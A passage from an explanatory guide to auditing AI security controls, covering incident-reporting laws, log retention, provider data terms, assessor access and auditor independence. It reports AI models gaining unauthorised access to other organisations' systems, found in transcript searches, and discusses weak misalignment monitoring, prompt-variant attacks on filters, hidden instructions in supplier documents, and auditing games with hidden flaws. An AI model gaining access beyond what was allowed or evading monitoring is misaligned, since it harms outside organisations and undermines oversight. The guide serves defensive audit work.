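Public accounts also differ on how many models took part. Bloomberg reported three, while OpenAI's technical report counts two in the Hugging Face intrusion. An assessor with access to the evaluation records could settle this by checking which model version issued each command. OpenAI's report also includes a plan of action, and an assessor would want test results for each promised correction.

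### Reports to authorities

Some laws require companies to report incidents to an authority, which leaves a dated copy of the report outside the company's control. An assessor can compare the authority's receipt with the incident file.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days after learning of it, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure |
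| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | A critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of the most advanced models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
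| GDPR | Organisations that control personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. State legislatures may amend either law again, so an assessor should check the current text.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident immediately after establishing a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The deadlines in the table are outer limits. A provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later, so the assessor should ask for both versions. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Staff who need to apply an urgent fix should first save a copy of the system and notify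 the authorities of the change.

Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, amendments to the Act postponed most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it may be delayed in practice because it applies only to systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk. A provider with a serious incident before the new dates should take legal advice rather than assume that it has no duty.

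The amendments may also have changed which authority receives the report. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider under the amendments, and it will receive some serious incident reports. The European Commission has published a draft reporting template, which could also serve as a checklist for an internal file.

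The EU AI Act has separate duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act made that incident reportable but may not cover future ones. An assessor therefore can't treat the absence of a report as proof that no incident occurred.

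For the retailer, the GDPR matters most. The retailer's regulator may ask whether the company became aware of the leak in January or on 3 July, when the customer complained. The GDPR also requires organisations to document every personal data breach, including those they don't have to report. The assessor can also compare the incident files with that record.

### Incident files in court

Lawyers often worry that a detailed file will help someone sue the company. If an engineer writes "we knew about the postcode gap in May and did nothing", a court may order the company to hand that sentence to the affected customers' lawyers. Some companies therefore write very little, or have their lawyers commission the investigation so that legal privilege protects it. Showing a privileged report to an outside assessor can weaken that protection in some countries, so a company that refuses to share one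 isn't necessarily hiding something. AIUC lists legal privilege among the things that incident-sharing schemes need to safeguard.

A sparse incident file also carries legal risks. Privilege generally protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so a court may still see the logs. A company that destroys records when it expects a lawsuit can face penalties, and one that kept no records will struggle to show that it acted promptly. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends documenting specific corrective steps, partly so that the company can show due diligence in a legal review.

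It is better to keep two documents. The incident file holds the facts: times, versions, preserved records, technical cause, correction and test results. Engineers should write it in plain language, without guessing who was to blame. A separate memo holds the lawyers' advice on liability, which the assessor doesn't need. If the company won't share the technical cause even under a confidentiality agreement, the assessor can still test the correction, but should report that nobody outside the company has checked whether it addressed the right fault.

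## How long AI security logs should be kept

Staff discovered the March leak 309 days after it happened, and only because the retailer still had the prompt. Assessors and investigators often need records this old, but the GDPR's storage limitation principle lets a company keep personal data in a form that identifies people only as long as necessary for the purpose for which it uses the data.

The retailer has to choose and justify its own retention period, the time it keeps a record before deleting it, because the GDPR doesn't give a number of days. An annual check of whether the filter blocks the right prompts can justify keeping the text of some prompts for about a year, but not all 1,000,000. Ana can also ask the retailer to erase her prompt. The retailer may refuse if, for example, it needs the prompt for a legal claim, but not merely because it wants a complete archive.

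An assessor should look for records that are too old as well as records that are missing. A query for the oldest entry is a good start. If the policy allows prompts to be kept for six months and the oldest is two years old, the deletion software isn't working.

### The EU AI Act's six-month minimum

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to keep its automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same six-month minimum for providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name.

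Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. If the retailer ranks job applicants with software on a vendor's servers and has no access to the logs, the duty to keep them would fall mainly on the vendor. An assessor should check the contract, because each company may assume the other is keeping the logs.

The AI Act's minimum retention period applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. A company therefore can't use the Act to justify logging applicants' full CVs.

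Neither duty applies yet, because the July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed both. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems covered by EU product legislation, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

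Some financial institutions will have to keep logs for longer. If EU financial services law regulates their internal governance, Articles 19 and 26 require them to keep the logs with the records they already keep under that law. The articles don't set a number of years, but retention periods for financial records can be long. For example, MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services, requires firms to keep electronic communications about client orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks.

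None of these minimums applies to the retailer's parcel assistant, so the retailer has to work out a period from its own needs.

### What a short retention period loses

The assessor needs records from the whole audit period but arrives after it ends. The table shows how much of the year would remain in the log under different retention periods.

| Retention period | Share of the year left on 1 January | Share left on 14 January |
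|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 25% (from 3 October) | 21% (from 16 October) |
| Six months | 50% (from 1 July) | 47% (from 14 July) |
| 12 months | 100% | 96% (from 14 January) |
| 15 months | 100% | 100% |

A six-month log would still have contained the leak of 2 July on 1 January, but not on 18 January, when staff began reading old prompts. To cover a full year, logs have to be kept for the audit period plus the time the assessor needs to collect the records, which is 15 months if the assessor may ask for records until the end of March.

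Late discovery causes a similar problem for investigators. Suppose a company discovers on 20 August that it was breached on 10 March, 163 days earlier. If it keeps logs for 90 days, the entries for 10 March would have been deleted on 8 June. If it keeps them for six months, those entries would last until 10 September, which gives investigators three weeks to copy them. But if the attacker had first tested the assistant on 12 February, the entries for that day would have been deleted on 12 August.

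An assessor can still do part of the audit by sampling during the year. Drawing 750 allowed prompts every quarter would give the same total as one sample of 3,000 in January and cover the whole year. If the log keeps only 90 days, an assessor who visits on the first day of each quarter would miss five days a year, because three of the quarters are longer than 90 days. Visiting every 12 weeks would avoid this.

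These samples are good enough to estimate how many attacks get through, but they would rarely preserve a particular attack. A sample of 750 from about 250,000 prompts has a 0.3% chance of including the prompt that caused the March leak, and about a 12% chance of including at least one of the 41 suspicious ones. The assessor should therefore also match ruleset releases to tickets at each visit. Doing this on 1 April would have exposed the unapproved change of 9 March while all 41 prompts were still in a 90-day log.

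### Logs lost before anyone looked

Companies may have fewer logs than their policies require. In a July 2026 Help Net Security interview, *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes incidents in which employees used AI tools without approval. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company and when, but they are frequently gone by the time her team arrives.

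Some companies come back after three days to say they can't find a log or never stored it. Wityak gives no figures, and her company sees organisations that have already had an incident, so these problems may be less common elsewhere. Even so, the retailer could easily check for both problems by having someone retrieve a random log entry from five months ago every quarter.

Software defaults can also cause log entries to be lost. UiPath's *Auditing LLM interactions* describes an audit log for AI document processing that shows entries for 60 days. Customers who need entries for longer have to export them. Customers can also turn off the saving of inputs and outputs.

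Gomez and colleagues give an invented audit finding, rated "medium" risk, in which routine deletion removed conversations before an investigation. The suggested remedy mentions 90 days as a possible retention period for flagged sessions. That rule would not have preserved the logs needed to investigate the breach of 10 March. It also would not have preserved those from the retailer's July leak, because the attack scored only 0.31 and nothing flagged the session.

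### What large AI providers keep

A model provider may keep its own copy of the prompts, but usually not for long. This table shows the retention terms for business customers that three providers had published as of November 2026, taken from OpenAI's *Your data*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*.

| Provider | Ordinary prompts | Flagged prompts | Strongest models |
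|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Zero retention available with approval, but OpenAI may withdraw it for specific customers |
| Anthropic | Deleted within 30 days | Up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 years | At least 30 days by default |
| Google Cloud | No abuse log unless a classifier flags them | Up to 90 days | All prompts and responses, for up to 30 days |

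These periods apply to the API or the cloud platform, and some features store data for longer. All three companies offer zero-retention arrangements, under which they don't store prompts and responses after processing them. Customers generally need approval for these arrangements.

Zero-retention contracts have exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and some of its functions store conversations until the customer deletes them. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists a feature that answers questions using Google Maps and stores prompts for 30 days, and customers cannot turn this storage off. An assessor who sees a zero-retention contract should therefore also ask which features the company uses.

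Providers have been changing their terms for the strongest models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention by default for its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through, and a system that doesn't keep each request can't connect them.

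Business customers objected to the rule, and Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported in September that Anthropic was backing away from it. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default minimum. However, eligible customers can temporarily use zero retention with the Fable models for internal business applications. A shop's public assistant may not qualify. Anthropic plans to replace the zero-retention option with a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

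OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar plan. Software looks for patterns across a customer's stored prompts, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any alert. The prompts stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under keys the customer controls. If this works, providers won't have to read customers' prompts to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers in August.

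Cloud platforms may have their own retention settings. Google Cloud doesn't recognise zero-retention approvals obtained directly from OpenAI, so the customer has to apply again for each project. AWS's *Data retention* shows how to query a model's retention mode on Amazon Bedrock. Watching an administrator run that query gives an assessor better evidence than a contract does.

The retailer still needs its own log under any of these terms. Thirty days is about 8% of the audit period, and providers keep these logs to police misuse, not to supply evidence for their customers' audits. Under a zero-retention contract, the retailer can still log prompts itself, but there is no outside copy of the text to check its log against.

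### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can override a retention period. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's past outputs as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users had asked for the deletion or privacy laws required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*).

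According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or customers with such an agreement, since OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the news organisations had identified.

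The dispute then moved to who could see the logs. In January 2026, a district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs in March.

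In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had destroyed millions of chat histories and misrepresented its ability to search its data. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI*, in the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs). In August, OpenAI told the court that it hadn't violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

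OpenAI's timeline of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, lists no ruling on sanctions up to 30 October 2026, though OpenAI could have left out a ruling against it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the case was awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November.

The case shows that a provider's standard terms may not describe what happened to a particular prompt. A company outside the exempt regions that used OpenAI's API between April and September 2025, without a zero-retention agreement, shouldn't state that OpenAI deleted its prompts after 30 days. An assessor should ask whether any legal order or dispute has changed the normal retention schedule at the company or any of its providers.

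### Different periods for different records

The retailer doesn't need one period for everything. The records that help most with an audit often contain the least personal data, so it could keep them longer:

| Record | Possible period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Saved prompt text, encrypted | 6 months | Allows investigation of breaches discovered within that time |
| Scores, outcomes, ruleset identifiers and session codes | 15 months | Covers the audit period and the assessor's work |
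| Samples of text drawn for the audit | Until the audit ends | Supports the estimate of missed attacks |
| Ruleset history, settings and change tickets | 3 years | Contains little personal data beyond staff names |
| Incident files | Until related legal claims expire | Supports the company's account of what it did |
| Monthly totals | No limit | Normally anonymous |

Under this schedule, the text of the March leak would have been deleted by 18 January. Staff could still have found 41 scores between 0.80 and 0.95. If the database log had also been kept for 15 months, they could have identified the order that the assistant disclosed and warned the customer. But they couldn't have used the original text to recreate the attack and test the correction.

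The session codes make the scores personal data, so the retailer has to either justify keeping the codes for the full 15 months or remove them earlier. Without the codes, it can no longer group one attacker's prompts.

Prompt text can outlast the retention schedule because copies may also be in the application's error log, the help desk's tickets and nightly backups. If the backups are kept for a year, text deleted from the main log after six months will still be in them. The assessor should ask for the oldest prompt in each of these places.

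### Holds after an incident

A hold suspends deletion for particular records. When staff open an incident file, they could place a hold on the attacker's sessions, the related database queries and the logs from the surrounding days. The retailer can then delete ordinary prompts after a short period and keep the few relevant to an incident for longer.

A hold can't recover log entries that have already been deleted. If the retailer kept entries for 90 days and discovered on 20 August that it had been breached on 10 March, a hold placed that day would save only the entries from 22 May onwards. Those might show the attacker returning, but not how the attacker first got in.

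Placing a hold automatically whenever the filter blocks a prompt would save time, but it would be unfair to customers whose prompts were blocked by mistake. A quarter of the blocked prompts in the retailer's sample were ordinary requests. Ana's address and the mention of her eczema cream would stay in the log longer than if the filter had let her message through. Staff should review automatic holds within a few weeks and release any that were placed on ordinary requests.

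Logs with a short retention period end up being kept indefinitely when a hold is too broad or nobody lifts it. Each hold therefore needs a reason, a scope, an owner and a review date. An assessor can test how holds work by using two test entries due for deletion the next day and having an administrator place a hold on one of them. Two days later, only the held entry should remain.

### Deleting text from an append-only log

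Some logs are designed to make deletion difficult. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the link to the next one, and write-once storage blocks deletion until its lock expires.

When entries reach the end of their retention period, the retailer can delete the oldest part of a hash chain as a block. If it keeps the last hash of the deleted part, signed by an outside witness, the remaining entries can still be verified from that hash. This doesn't help when Ana asks the retailer to erase one prompt from the middle of the log.

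The retailer can encrypt the text of each prompt with a separate key before logging it. The log holds the encrypted text, and the keys are kept in another system that allows deletion. When the retailer destroys the key to Ana's prompt, nobody can read the text, but the encrypted version stays in the log and every hash still matches. Even if the retailer saved all 1,000,000 prompts, 32-byte keys would take up about 32 megabytes.

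The hashes must be computed from the encrypted text. If the software hashed the original words, someone could still confirm a guess at a short prompt after the key was deleted. Using one key for a whole month would also be a mistake, because deleting it to erase Ana's prompt would erase everyone else's prompts from that month.

After the retailer destroys the key, an assessor can still verify that the entry existed, when the filter logged it, its score and which ruleset applied, but can no longer judge whether the block was right. A dishonest employee could destroy keys to hide an attack, so the retailer should require two people to approve each destruction and should log the time and reason. If an unusual number of destroyed keys come from one week, the assessor should ask why.

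A regulator might not accept key destruction as full erasure, because the encrypted text still exists and someone could read it if a copy of the key survived in a backup or the encryption later proved weak. The entry's session code and time remain readable and may still identify Ana.

Destroying a key has no effect on copies that don't depend on it, such as an export that an investigator has already decrypted or a provider's copy encrypted with a different key. For example, Google Cloud doesn't encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with customers' keys, so a customer who destroys a key still has to wait for Google to delete the prompts in those logs.

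## How much the assessor may see and how far to rely on the audited organisation

Keeping a log for 15 months and protecting it from alteration achieves little if the assessor is not allowed to open it. Assessors who want wide access argue that original records support firmer conclusions than a company's summaries. Companies reply that each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. An assessor who copied the retailer's files would hold Ana's address, the threshold an attacker has to stay below, and a description of every weakness staff have not yet fixed.

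Attackers do target assessors. METR, a Californian non-profit, evaluates advanced AI models and holds confidential information from the companies that build them. It disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit (METR, 2026). In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an address METR had exposed by mistake. METR treated both events as near misses and spent more on security. The retailer should ask its own assessor where it will keep the copied records, who can open them and when it will delete them.

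### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assessor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then states positively that the control operated effectively throughout the year. A SOC 2 Type 2 opinion gives this level of assurance. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, much of it asking questions and comparing figures, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest the control had failed. An assessor who did very little work could truthfully report the same thing, so the reader needs to know what the assessor did.

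An assessor who has promised reasonable assurance but can't get the evidence shouldn't switch to limited assurance. Missing evidence isn't a valid reason for the switch under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. The assessor should instead qualify the opinion, which means naming the part that nobody could check. If the gap undermines most of the conclusion, the assessor should decline to give an opinion.

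If the retailer refuses to show any prompt text, the assessor can still match the 25 releases to the tickets and recompute all 1,000,000 decisions from the scores. In a fair opinion, the assessor would then state that the filter applied its configured rules and that the approved threshold was in force for about 345 days, but that they reached no conclusion on whether the filter blocked the right prompts. The same applies to an assessor who skips log inspection under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines.

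The report should include the retailer's reason for refusing, but even a good reason doesn't make up for the missing evidence. The pattern of refusals can also be informative. A company that withholds all prompt text probably has a privacy policy, but the assessor should ask more questions if it withholds only the text from three weeks in March.

### Four kinds of information

Gomez and colleagues sort the information an AI company's internal auditors might see into four kinds. The last two columns of the table apply these kinds to the retailer.

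| Kind | Examples | Tests it permits | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Safety policies, governance frameworks, organisation charts | Check that the filter has an owner and that nobody approves their own changes | Whether staff follow the policy |
| Procedural | Control designs, system documentation, internal reports | Trace on paper which inputs should pass through the filter | Whether the live system matches the paper |
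| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal test results | Match complaints to incident files, and ask why the threshold rose in March | Whether the records include every event |
| Technical | Logs, monitoring systems, code, model evaluations | Match releases to tickets, recompute decisions, read samples of prompts | Whether the filter will stop new kinds of attack |

An assessor can form an opinion on the design of controls from structural and procedural information, but needs technical information to form one on how the controls operated over a year. Technical information also does the most damage if it leaks. Gomez and colleagues point out that in-house teams reduce this exposure but raise more doubts about independence than outside firms do.

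The retailer's internal auditor could read the 3,200 sampled prompts, and the outside assessor could then pick 320 of them at random to reread. At ten seconds each, rereading them would take less than an hour. If the two readers disagreed on more than a few, the assessor would have to read the rest.

### Tiers, clean rooms and time limits

For technical information, Gomez and colleagues list three ways to manage the risk: tiered access, clean rooms, and access with limits on time and volume. A company can use all three at once.

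Under tiered access, different people see different records. The retailer could give the whole audit team the scores, outcomes and ruleset identifiers, which are enough to recompute every decision. Two named readers could see the sampled text and estimate how many attacks got through, and one specialist could see the attacks that still work and retest them. METR (2026) describes a similar system for its own staff, with six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

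With tiered access, the person who signs the opinion may not see the evidence for its most important sentence. At the retailer, that person should at least read the three missed attacks on which the estimated detection rate depends.

A clean room is a closed computing environment, or sometimes a physical room, where the assessor can search and read records but can't take copies. The assessor can run nearly every test there that full access would allow, including rerunning July's blocked prompts through the classifier used that month. The assessor leaves with counts and notes, usually after the company has checked them for secrets.

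That check gives the company a chance to remove an awkward finding. The contract should therefore limit removals to personal data and genuine secrets, and let the assessor report that the company removed something. The company also decides what goes into the room, so it could load an edited copy of the log. If an outside witness holds the log's Merkle root, the assessor can recompute the root inside the room and compare it with the witness's copy. Someone should keep a sealed copy of the room's contents for any later review.

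Limits on time and volume make a stolen account less useful. If the assessor's account can open 100 prompts an hour, a thief who has it for eight hours can open at most 800. One reader would need 32 hours for the sample of 3,200, so an account that expires after five working days would last long enough. At 20 prompts an hour, the same work would take 160 hours, and the assessor would probably settle for a smaller sample and a wider interval. Searches that return only counts don't need such a tight limit.

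A short session also rules out tests that take time. An assessor who visits for one week in January can't see whether an exception due to end on 31 January did end, and may not see whether a weekend alert reaches anyone. Quarterly visits would help, especially if the assessor chooses the dates. They also help when a company keeps its logs only briefly.

### When another company runs the model

The retailer's provider may have its own filter, which the retailer can't inspect. The assessor has to work from the provider's reports, the contract and the retailer's own tests.

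If the provider has a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the assessor should look first at its dates. A report for the year to 30 September doesn't cover the last three months of the retailer's audit period. Providers often fill this gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has verified that statement. The report should also list the controls that the provider expects its customers to operate, such as protecting their access keys. If the retailer doesn't operate them, it can't rely on the provider's clean opinion.

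A provider's disclosures can reveal failures that customers couldn't find themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The gap in filtering lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A customer testing the ordinary service would probably have missed it, because it affected a different stream of traffic.

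A contract sets out what the provider has promised and what the customer can claim if the provider breaks those promises. Useful terms include notice of model changes, deadlines for reporting incidents, and a right for the customer's assessor to read detailed audit reports. Only records or tests can show that the provider kept to these terms.

The retailer's own tests show how the whole service responded to particular prompts on a particular day. If an attack fails, the tester often can't tell whether the provider's filter or the model's training stopped it. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic warns a model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth. Anthropic also cautions against relying on refusal rates alone. The retailer should therefore test whole conversations, mix in ordinary requests and record the settings so that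 someone else can repeat the test. It should get the provider's permission first, because a provider may suspend an account that sends attacks.

Both companies can miss some risks, such as an instruction that a supplier hides in a product document. The retailer's filter doesn't screen those documents, and the provider's contract may make customers responsible for whatever they send to the model. Both companies could then pass their own audits even though nobody had checked the document.

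The assessor can look for such gaps by listing each of the assistant's inputs, tools and outputs, and noting for each which company protects it and what evidence there is. If nobody protects an item, that is a finding against the retailer, which chose to put the assistant on its website. If the provider protects an item but won't share evidence, the opinion should exclude that control by name.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

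In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and its feedback didn't change any of their conclusions.

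Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the reviewers had no logs to check Anthropic's account of the examples against, so they couldn't measure how often the monitoring failed.

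Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to this review. It did reply to a METR report the following month on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much wider access for that report, including staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

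Wide access for the assessor can thus leave the public with little more than a verdict. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR but was giving her own views, objects to this, arguing that outsiders can tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones only if the evaluators publish their evidence and methods. Redactions can be lighter than this. METR stated that the information redacted from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, was not important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

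The retailer's assessor can't publish customers' prompts, but can publish each test, the number of items checked, the number of failures and a list of what the retailer withheld. The terms of a pilot at OpenAI offer a model for that list. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask the evaluation group Apollo Research to redact confidential evidence, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

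### Who pays, who chooses and who tests

Most assessors depend on the companies they assess for fees, access or both. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements, including on impartiality, for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on general rules for certification bodies, which forbid them to sell a company advice on its management system and then certify that system. But the company still chooses and pays the certification body, so one that fails clients too often may lose them to a rival.

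Under AIUC-1, the vendor chooses the auditor, who collects evidence and writes the report. AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and offers insurance to certified companies. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers these incentives the most serious question about the scheme. He compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step.

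AIUC's founders answer that a lenient certificate would cost them money, since AIUC would bear losses on the certified agents it insures. This argument is reasonable, but a buyer may not have the figures needed to judge its strength. Leniency costs AIUC little if few certified agents are insured or if other insurers carry most of the losses. Insurance also does not discourage harm that nobody claims for, such as the disclosure of one customer's address.

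Zeltser still regards an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest. The retailer should also ask who ran each test and whether the auditor repeated any of them.

METR, by contrast, says that donations fund its work and that AI companies have provided it with access and free use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this doesn't make METR independent. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

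Anthropic has since given a team of six employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's evidence is a fair answer to anyone who expects METR to approve whatever it sees, but not to the objection that Anthropic could end the access.

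### The weakest-link rule

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. The evidence scale is based on who could have altered the records. Another is based on who controls the assessor: self-review scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, a separate organisation paid by the audited company scores 2, and an organisation with enforceable access rights, appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company, scores 3.

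The remaining scale measures whether the assessor's AI tools share components with the system under audit. Suppose the assessor has an AI model read the 3,000 allowed prompts, and the filter's classifier runs on the same model. If the filter and the assessor's model each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are uncorrelated, 4% of attacks will get past both. In general, if each misses a share *p* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that gets past both is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). A correlation of 0.5 raises the figure to 12%. At a correlation of 1 it is 20%, and the assessor's model finds none of the attacks that the filter missed.

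Adding more readers of the same kind doesn't help much. If the correlation between readers is *ρ*, *n* readers are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, five readers are worth about 1.7 opinions, and a thousand are worth fewer than two. A person who repeats the check gets the top grade on this scale, although people and models may find the same prompts difficult.

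The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If an outside firm paid by the retailer has people read the prompts but relies on an editable deployment record, the audit's grades are 2, 3 and 1, so its overall grade is 1. An average would give 2 and hide that an engineer could have rewritten the record. Reports should still give all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander propose, because the lowest grade alone would hide any improvement on the other scales.

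Their headline figure needs more caution. They calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, using an audit team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Nobody measured this in a real audit. They assume that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent, and that the internal team has a 60% chance of reporting a fault; different values would change the figure. They also calculate that such an audit would detect nothing in half the classes of fault. That result doesn't depend on the two assumed values, but it depends on how the model matches faults to the kinds of independence needed to find them.

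### Whether wider access improves the findings

No published experiment appears to have given audit teams different levels of access to the same AI security controls and compared what they found. The nearest evidence comes from METR's work with Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the August report. The public version put AI's speed-up of Anthropic's research at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

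In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version of the report and other internal data, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When METR (2026) reviewed the same section of the February report in May, it found the evidence inadequate, partly because of a weak staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", but accepted the conclusion on other evidence. Wider access may not explain the sharper finding in November, because the models had also changed and METR had seen some non-public material for the earlier review too.

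Preparing records for an outsider can uncover problems before the outsider reads anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search found three incidents. While assembling files for METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. The discovery is good evidence that the request for files helped, though Anthropic might eventually have found the transcripts anyway.

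A fair experiment would need faults whose number the organisers know in advance. AI researchers already run "auditing games", in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that investigators have often done well in these games but failed in a recent one, and that success may not carry over to real audits.

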